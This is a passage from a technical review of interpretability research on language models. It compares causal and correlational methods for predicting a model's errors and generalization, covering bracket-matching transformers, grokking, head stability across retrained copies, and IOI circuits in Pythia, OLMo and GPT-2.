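| City task, both examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions with an added option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter request reworded | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores depends on how much the change disrupts the model. When both examples in the city task came from Vietnam, which lowered the model's accuracy by one point, the best confidence score did about as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, which lowered accuracy by 18 points, the result for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

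On unchanged prompts, counterfactual simulation was best only on IOI and the city task. On the exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, it scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU covers subjects as different as abstract algebra and international law. Their causal model describes only the multiple-choice format that the subjects share, so it leaves out how the language model computes each answer.

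Counterfactual simulation differs from the other methods in both the activations it uses and what it does with them. To test whether causal variables are better predictors in themselves, we can compare the same type of classifier at two locations, the causal variable and the last token of the prompt. For the exam questions and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is at the last token, so the scores are almost identical. On the other six changes, the classifiers average 0.81 at the causal variable and 0.70 at the last token. This supports the claim that causal variables predict errors more reliably, though not in every case. On the rephrased IOI prompts, a classifier trained on background activations scored 0.749, while the one trained on the causal variable scored 0.665.

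A part of the model can also have a strong causal effect without predicting errors. Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some in early layers had strong effects and predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables in these early subspaces whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If so, the variables would differ too little between successes and failures to be useful predictors.

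None of the ten changes uses arbitrary symbols, so the results don't directly test the copying explanation, but the same method could. If a position subspace found with ordinary names also predicted errors on symbolized IOI prompts, that would be good evidence that the model computes the position the same way for both.

### Predicting which rule a model follows

Li and colleagues studied a case in which the training data fit two different rules. Their models classify strings of opening and closing brackets as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The rules are

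$$\text{counting: } o(n)=c(n),\qquad \text{nesting: } o(n)=c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

so nesting also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | Training and ID test |
| `()))` | invalid | invalid | Training and ID test |
| `())(` | valid | invalid | OOD test |

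The training set contains only strings on which the rules agree, and the OOD test contains only strings on which they disagree. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD strings that a model rejects. A model that follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the initial weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 scored at least 90% by the nesting rule. Another 18 accepted any OOD string that began with an opening bracket. These 18 can't have relied on that shortcut for ID strings, since many invalid ID strings also begin with an opening bracket. Their ID accuracy therefore didn't reveal how they would treat OOD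 strings.

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from the end of a string. They call position $j$ a violation if $o(j)<c(j)$. In `())(`, the only violation is at the third symbol. A hierarchical head separates violations from other positions by how much attention it gives them, and does so on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all of these heads belong to two types:

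- A violation-detecting head attends more to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise to the other positions.

Every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket never violates the nesting rule. A sign-matching head should therefore attend to the positions that obey the rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ID data scored above 50% on the OOD test. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting. The next table gives AUC-ROC values for identifying which models learned nesting, among models not used to fit the predictor.

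| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head on ID data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention on ID data | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's depth, width and weight decay predicted its behavior better than its attention did when the predictor had been fitted to models with similar settings. For an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, these settings predicted little better than chance, while attention still had some predictive value. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though they don't use the idea of a violation. ID attention therefore contains information about the rule, but these results give little reason to prefer the hierarchical interpretation.

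### When a predictive head works against the rule

Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that no head's attention could track violations. OOD accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, so the result does not depend on disrupting all the heads at once. Sign-matching heads therefore interfere with the nesting rule, even though they occur more often in models that follow it.

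For this comparison, however, they classified heads by their behavior on OOD strings, while their predictions use heads classified on ID strings. The two classifications differ because 25% of the heads that are sign-matching on ID data consistently favor violations on OOD data. When they grouped heads by ID behavior, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The reversal holds for heads that are sign-matching on OOD data, but it doesn't show that the signal used for prediction generally works against the rule.

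Ablation reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on OOD accuracy. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, which is unsurprisingly low given that the ID effect was almost always close to zero. An experimenter who tested these models only on ID strings would have concluded that their attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits compensate on ID data and become unreliable on OOD data. Redundant circuits could likewise compensate on Song and colleagues' ordinary prompts and become unreliable on their symbolized ones.

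A second experiment used 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions and differ mainly in their random seeds. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", they should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

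Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of ID sentences, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found such a head in 59 models, and 76% of these followed the main-clause rule on OOD sentences. Given the reported recall of 85%, about 53 of the 79 models followed this rule, so guessing it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Among models without the head, about 40% followed the rule, so the head is informative but far from decisive.

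It's also unclear why this head should indicate the main-clause rule, because the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in ID sentences, and a head that attends to the first one would show the same pattern. Ablating the heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy perfect, which gives no evidence that the models need them for either rule. This experiment didn't reproduce the reversal seen in the bracket models, which Li and colleagues present only as proof that such cases exist.

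### Correlational and causal evidence

The two studies need not conflict, because they predict different things from different evidence.

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Prompts given to one pretrained model | Small models trained on the same task |
| What they predict | Whether an answer is correct | Which rule a model follows |
| Internal evidence | Activations on the new prompt | Attention on familiar data only |

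A head that is present in most nesting models can help identify other nesting models, even if it plays no part in applying the rule. It might be a side effect of learning the rule, for instance. But its presence can't help predict which prompts a given model will get wrong, because the head is there for every prompt. Predicting those errors requires something that changes between prompts, and a variable the model uses to choose its answer is a good candidate.

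Li and colleagues nevertheless argue more broadly that interpretability should be instrumentalist, meaning that a scientific concept is justified if it predicts what we observe, whether or not it describes something real. On this view, it can be useful to say that a model represents nesting even if no component implements the rule the way its attention pattern suggests.

Li and colleagues give several reasons not to treat causal experiments as the only standard. Different explanations often fit the same intervention, and telling them apart takes precise, resource-intensive ablations. Explanations that pass causal tests may still fail on new data, and interventions can disturb processes the experimenter did not mean to change. For example, gene editing with CRISPR can activate a gene that suppresses tumors. The cells that survive tend to be those in which this response is defective, which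 confounds cancer research. Correlational studies remain useful in genetics, and Li and colleagues see no reason why mechanisms should be easier to isolate in neural networks.

Huang and colleagues make the main opposing argument, which is that nothing ensures that a feature the model does not use will keep tracking its behavior when the data change. Their comparison of classifiers supports this. The results of Li and colleagues also support it to some extent, since the AUC-ROC of hierarchical heads falls from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen training settings. This kind of evidence is also much harder to obtain for large pretrained models, because nobody can train hundreds of copies of one to establish which correlations hold.

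Correlational evidence can be enough to decide whether to trust a model, if the model resembles those in which researchers measured the correlation. Causal evidence matters more when the aim is to explain or change a behavior. Someone who strengthened sign-matching heads because they predict nesting might make the model worse at nesting. The claim that induction heads explain why a model succeeds on unfamiliar symbols is also causal, so finding that they are more common in successful models would not establish it.

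### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers usually explain a model by simplifying it, for instance by keeping only a few directions in its activations. They then assume that the simplified model behaves like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by running both models on new data.

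They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 levels deep, to predict the type of each closing bracket. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. In the second layer, a model attends to the most recent unmatched bracket, using the depth of nesting that the first layer has computed. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways:

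- Reducing the keys and queries to their few strongest directions, using singular value decomposition.
- Grouping the keys and queries into clusters and replacing each with the center of its cluster.
- Putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

The simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still succeeded, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Clustering had a similar problem. Both methods seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that matter on harder strings. Someone relying on either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

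Putting all the attention on one position caused the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. At these depths, the original often attends most to the right bracket but also attends somewhat to others, which can lead it to the wrong answer. A simplification that matches the original on one OOD test can therefore differ from it on another.

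Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads matched the original less well in the unfamiliar languages, especially when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. For one head that behaves like an induction head, keeping 16 of its 64 key and query dimensions preserved 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. The head seems to need more dimensions to copy words in unfamiliar languages than in Java.

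One possible cause is that models represent some important features only weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Simplifying the network to its two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the simplified network kept at least four directions.

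Song and colleagues' "keep" edit, which limits heads to the bridge subspace, is also a simplification of this kind. They estimated the subspace from weights instead of activations on particular texts, so it may depend less on familiar data. However, the subspace could still be enough for copying in one setting but not in another.

### Predicting failure from where a model stores facts

An explanation is more convincing if it accounts for failures as well as successes. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks that each require a transformer to combine two facts. The transformer generalized out of distribution on only one task, and the difference between the circuits it learned for the two tasks suggests why.

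The first task is composition. The model should use "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" to complete "Barack's wife is born in" with "1964", without writing the intermediate step. Wang and colleagues generated 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. The training data also included many two-step combinations, but only of facts from a group containing 95% of the total. The ID test uses new combinations of facts from this group, and the OOD test uses combinations of the remaining 5%. The model has therefore learned every fact it needs for the OOD test, but was never trained to combine those facts.

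The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when its ID test accuracy was at most 9.2%. Training for about 50 times as long brought ID accuracy close to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. OOD accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues patched in hidden states from prompts with a different entity or relation and measured how often the answer changed. The lower layers of the trained model look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, Michelle, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Because layers do not share weights, the upper layers need their own copies of any facts used in the second step. Storing a copy of a fact there does not reduce the training loss if the fact never appears in that step.

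This explanation predicts that the model will complete the first step on OOD questions and fail at the second. The activations are consistent with this, since those in the middle layers contain the linking entity and the second relation on OOD questions, just as they do on ID ones.

In the second task, comparison, the model must identify the younger of two people whose ages it has learned. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. The model also succeeds on OOD facts. An induction circuit avoids the storage problem differently, by copying from the prompt. Success at copying new symbols is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine facts stored only in its weights.

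The storage explanation also suggests that sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help the model generalize, because both would then have access to the same facts. When Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four layers and the last four, the model began to generalize out of distribution, although much more slowly than in distribution. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the analysis of the original model alone, because the explanation predicted the effect of a change that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

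Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea further with transformers that apply the same four layers repeatedly. With one pass, the model failed completely on OOD combinations. With two passes it began to succeed, converging after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes it needed only about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as two passes and also computed the linking entity, but it never succeeded, so the extra computation alone can't explain the improvement.

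Sharing weights may not be enough for full OOD generalization. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a transformer with two passes was still far from perfect on OOD combinations, and attributes the remaining errors to how the model represents information rather than where it stores facts. The amount of practice combining facts may also matter. The training data in *DiscoLoop* contained two combinations for every fact in the group used for combinations, while Kohli and colleagues used about seven. Wang and colleagues had found that a higher ratio speeds up ID generalization, so the less successful transformer in *DiscoLoop* may have had too little practice to learn the general procedure.

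*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that repeating layers improved OOD composition but did not make it perfect. It cites an earlier experiment that used the same kind of data and brought OOD accuracy to nearly 100% by training a model to write out the intermediate step. The storage explanation also fits this result, because once "Michelle" is in the text, the model can look up her year of birth in its lower layers, as it would for any question about a single fact.

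## Repeating the test on other models

Most of the experiments so far explain one trained copy of a model. If a developer trained that model again, or trained a different one, parts of the explanation might still hold. It helps to separate what could carry over:

| What carries over | What one would find in the other model |
|---|---|
| Positions | The heads that do the work are in the same places |
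| Types of head | Heads with the same function exist and matter for the task |
| Algorithm | The model goes through the same steps, perhaps with other heads |
| Method | The same procedure finds the important heads, whatever they are |

The copying explanation claims that models succeed on unfamiliar input by following a particular rule, so finding that another model uses a different algorithm would count against it. The same general rule could run on different attention heads in each model, so the explanation doesn't require the heads to be in the same positions.

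### Head positions in retrained copies

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads with the same number in separately trained models don't necessarily correspond. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, would not change the model's output. To compare two models, researchers therefore have to look for a matching head.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 small GPT-like architectures. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer model, which has the size of GPT-2 small. The copies differed only in their random seeds. For a head $h$ in copy $m$, the stability score is

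$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\!\left(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{j}(p)\right)$$

where $A(p)$ is a head's full table of attention weights on prompt $p$, $N$ is the number of copies and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. In words, they find the most similar head in each of the other copies and average the similarities. They used 100 prompts.

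Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. It was largest in models with 8 and 12 layers, where the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that also shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

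These scores are hard to read as absolute amounts of agreement, because very different heads can get a high one. Compare a head that attends equally to all tokens so far with a perfect previous-token head. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, the similarity of their attention tables is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T}{T}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer, and part of that drop may come from the measure itself. The dip in the middle layers may also be partly a matter of how easy it is to find a match. Heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, so several candidates will do, while those in the middle are more distinctive.

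The middle layers matter for induction, however. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that all five induction heads of a 12-layer model are in layers 7 and 8. A researcher looking for induction heads in a new copy of a model should therefore search again instead of reusing a list.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream's stability with a different score, which ignores rotations, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. If the finding is right, it fits the idea that heads in different copies can contribute to similar overall representations, but it does not show that the copies share anything as specific as Song and colleagues' bridge subspace.

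### Different heads and different success out of distribution

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares six copies of a model with 51 million parameters. The training data contained children's stories and a retrieval task, in which the model has to recall a secret code stated earlier in a text, after other material. All six copies learned the task, but the heads that seemed to specialize in it differed. In one copy, they were four heads in the first of the eight layers, while in the other five copies they were in the last three layers.

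Removing the four first-layer heads lowered that copy's accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. In a second copy, removing its own late heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first copy lowered it to 25%. The paper concludes that both copies use those four heads. Head numbering is arbitrary, so that would be a strange coincidence. The random heads removed for comparison in the second copy came from its last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

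The paper also suggests that the second copy generalizes better because its circuit is spread over more layers. On a harder test, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, it reached 66%, against 33% for the first copy. Two copies are too few to establish this, and the paper's own results for the first copy point elsewhere:

| Training step | ID accuracy | ID, four heads removed | OOD accuracy | OOD, four heads removed |
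|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 40% | 94% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 15% | 22% | 13% |

At step 800, this copy scored far above the 33% used in the comparison on the OOD test. By step 4,000 it had lost most of that ability, although it still needed the same four heads for familiar prompts. So knowing which heads a model needs for a familiar task doesn't tell us whether it will succeed when the gap is longer. What those heads do, or something in the rest of the model, must have changed between the two steps.

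### The algorithm for indirect object identification

IOI is the best task for comparing algorithms because researchers have a detailed account of it in one model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 heads in GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is repeated.
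2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this signal to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Induction heads help with the first step. At the second "John", they attend to the word after the first "John", which also reveals that the name has occurred before. They do not copy the answer, since copying the word after "John" would favor "went". A model with good duplicate-token heads may therefore do nearly as well on IOI without its induction heads.

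In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether this algorithm lasts through training and appears in models of different sizes. They found circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which have 154 public snapshots from training.

Individual heads changed function during training, while performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another, which had favored the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function late in training, just as a head in the last layer gained it.

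Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm by using path patching on each step of IOI. They divided the effect of the heads that should carry out a step by the effect of all the heads that could. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were also high in larger Pythia models. This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change. Some variation is still possible, since a share of 50% means that other heads account for half of the effect.

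The models also differed. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models do. Some heads lower the score of the names they attend to. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 but help in Pythia, because in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the repeated name.

All of this evidence comes from one model family. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether the consistency extends to other families, or to harder tasks that more kinds of algorithms could solve.

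### Four tasks in three model families

Xu compared three models from different families or training pipelines: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its MLP blocks, and about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters, for each token. Xu chose heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to other heads in the same layers. Half of the 500 IOI prompts reversed the order of the names, so always choosing the second name would not work.

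The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each type of head.

| Model | Accuracy intact | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

Removing previous-token heads ruins performance in one model but improves it in the other two. Taken at face value, this means that even the types of head that matter differ between models.

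Accuracy is a poor guide here, though. Intact OLMoE already scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6% because some other token, such as a function word, outranks both names on about 41% of prompts. Nearly all of the 26-point gain must therefore come from pushing such tokens below the right name rather than from choosing better between the names. Accuracy can also hide a real effect. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed its accuracy, but it reduced the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95.

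Removing induction heads had a small effect, but Xu's threshold selects only three of them in Pythia 1B and four in OLMoE, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Song and colleagues removed 50 heads from each of their eight models. Xu's result shows that these few heads are not needed for ordinary IOI, as we would expect from the GPT-2 account if other heads can also detect the repeated name.

Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a series of days, months or numbers. In variable binding, it reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. This table gives the removal that Xu treats as most important for each task. "Task heads" are the five heads selected using that task's attention pattern.

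| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task heads, −69 | Task heads, −1 (but a smaller lead for right answers) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task heads, −38 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task heads, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Variable binding is the closest of the four to copying from the prompt, and induction heads mattered most for it. Removing them lowered accuracy by 14 points in Pythia 1B, 18 in OLMo and about 6 in OLMoE.

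### Five outcomes of removing heads

To describe these results, Xu sorts the outcomes into five categories.

| Category | What removal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest loss for that model and task, at least three times the control | Previous-token heads in Pythia 1B on IOI |
| Secondary cause | A clear loss, at least three times the control, but another set matters more | S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B on IOI |
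| Correlate | Little or no loss, though the heads attend where expected | Name-mover heads in Pythia 1B on IOI |
| Interferer | Accuracy rises, even when the heads are removed one at a time | Task heads in Pythia 1B on variable binding |
| Null | No more effect than the control | Task heads in OLMoE on the successor task |

The interferers show why heads need to be removed singly as well as together. Removing Pythia 1B's five task heads raised its accuracy on variable binding from 49% to 86%. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, and Xu suggests that their output competes with the real computation. When Xu excluded such heads and removed the next five instead, accuracy fell by 16 points. In OLMo, the same exclusion discarded heads that help with the task and left a set whose removal did almost nothing, so the method needed adjusting from one model to another.

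Xu does not always follow the thresholds. Xu counts OLMo's name-mover heads as a secondary cause of IOI, although their effect is only 1.8 times the control's. On the successor task, removing OLMo's task heads lowers performance by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowers it by 58 on average, so the ratio is 1.4.

Sets of heads can also overlap in function. In Pythia 1B, removing name-mover heads alone raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. Someone who tested only the name-mover heads would have concluded that they don't contribute to the task. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that backup heads in GPT-2 start copying the name only after the usual heads are disabled. Which heads count as part of the circuit therefore depends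 partly on which removals an experimenter tries.

### How far to trust the grid

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same most important type of head with a comparable effect. Variable binding is an exception, since previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points. Requiring similar effect sizes also makes agreement less likely.

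Xu drew ten random sets of heads as a control but published that comparison only for the heads chosen for each task. The study's most striking figure, −82 for previous-token heads, has no such control. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether Pythia 1B then chose the wrong name or produced some other word.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* selects heads using a selectivity score, defined as a head's attention to its target divided by what each position would receive if attention were uniform. In a text of 256 tokens, this score can't exceed about 255, yet one previous-token head has a reported score of 27,776. Such a score would be possible if the divisor were instead the head's actual average attention to the other positions. A head with 99% of its attention on the previous token would then score about 25,000, and a head would need only about 16% of its attention on its target to reach the threshold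 of 50 for induction heads.

Xu finds that Pythia 1B's name-mover heads are not needed for IOI, which directly conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name-mover and copy-suppressing heads explain most of the final step in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The results may differ because the heads were selected differently. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads that passed a test of function and whose removal hurt the answer. Xu selected heads by attention alone. In GPT-2, negative name-mover heads attend to the same name as ordinary ones but lower its score. If Xu's five heads include both kinds, removing them could have little effect or even improve the answer. Testing both selections on the same prompts would show whether this explains the conflict.

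Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on top of previous-token heads, because removing these heads lowers OLMoE's performance the most on three of four tasks. On one of the three, greater-than, the drop is 6 points, compared with 5 for removing the task heads. That leaves two clear cases in a single model, and one of them, variable binding, looks the same in OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model.

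This single-author preprint uses one trained copy of each model, so we can't separate differences between families from differences between random seeds. All four tasks use ordinary words and numbers. The results show how familiar tasks can depend on different heads, but they don't test whether the models handle new symbols differently.

### Does GPT-2 small solve the task?

Xu states that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI. In Xu's test, the model ranked the right name above the other on 57% of prompts, little better than guessing, and the right name was the most likely next token on only 13%. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' result, which much of the literature relies on. They tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, and it ranked the right name higher on 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

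A stricter test also contradicts Xu. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small write its own continuation and counted it as correct only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

The likely explanation is a confusion between two models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper, "GPT-2 124M" refers to a model with GPT-2's architecture trained on a different collection of web text. If the 57% comes from this model, it isn't evidence about the original GPT-2. It would still be a useful warning that two models with the same architecture and size can differ in whether they can do the task at all. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model also learns IOI, so the task doesn't require one billion parameters.

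A result can also fail to repeat when the prompts change. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. Their score counts any word other than the correct name as a failure, so the model may often have continued with something like "the" instead of the wrong name. Either way, changing an object that is irrelevant to the rule changed accuracy by more than 80 points.

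They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. One feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was far more active on the failures. But removing it did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated the prompts again with five random seeds and tested the same trained model, failure on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five runs.

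### Change under further training

Developers often continue training a model after researchers have analyzed it. How much the circuit changes seems to depend on how different the new training is. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* follows a 124-million-parameter model whose training moved from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads met the threshold for induction before and after the switch. But the second phase lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens, and the two collections are similar.

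In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a more drastic change, retraining an ordinary language model as a masked diffusion model. Unlike an ordinary language model, a masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several passes and can use the text on both sides of them. They compared two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, with Dream and DiffuLLaMA, the masked diffusion versions that other researchers had made from them.

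For each task, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and kept the top 1,000 in each model. They measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either set. The counts below are approximate conversions from that measure. The depth is the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

| Task | Shared, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Shared, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Depth, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Depth, Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
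|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly keeps the old mechanism for tasks where the earlier text is enough to find the answer, and reorganizes it for tasks that require the whole sequence. The layers where the computation happens support this conclusion better than the number of shared connections does. Qwen2.5 and Dream share more connections for filling in a phrase than for IOI, even though the phrase-filling computation moves about ten layers earlier.

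Removing the shared connections lowered accuracy on IOI to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of the others left it at 92.4%. A model can therefore rely mostly on a minority of the important connections for a task, so low overlap alone doesn't mean that it has changed its algorithm.

The comparison includes only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, which was about a fifth of the Countdown questions. It leaves out the problems that Dream learned to solve and Qwen2.5 could not, where a new mechanism would be most likely. Retraining also changed both the objective and the data, so the study can't show which change moved the computation.

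### Which models researchers have tested

Evidence about repetition and evidence about unfamiliar input come mostly from different models.

| Kind of test | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Matching heads between retrained copies | GPT-like models | 7 to 124 million |
| Following circuits through training | Pythia | 70 million to 2.8 billion |
| Comparing families on ordinary tasks | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | About 1 billion active |
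| Comparing a model before and after a new kind of training | Qwen2.5, Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| Removing induction heads on symbolized prompts | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo, Gemma | 7 to 11 billion |
| Removing induction heads on symbolized word problems | Llama 2 and 3 | 7 to 70 billion |

Apart from Dream, which is from 2025, these models date from 2024 or earlier. Song and colleagues' results on eight models give some reason to think that the need for induction heads on symbolized prompts is not limited to one model family. But they tested only one copy of each model, and similar losses could come from different algorithms. Quirke's transfer test covered three families, but it used ordinary questions.

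There is less evidence for larger models. According to Xu, a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, uses different specific heads for the same task than small models do. Luger and colleagues showed that Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, also has induction heads, but not that it needs them for unfamiliar symbols.

An informative next experiment would compare ordinary and symbolized prompts on several copies of one model trained from different random seeds. Bali and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained Pythia models with nine seeds each, although the smaller models may do too poorly on symbols to be useful. If the copying explanation is correct, the induction heads may be in different places in each copy, but removing them should reduce performance more on symbolized prompts than on ordinary ones in every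 copy that succeeds on symbolized prompts.
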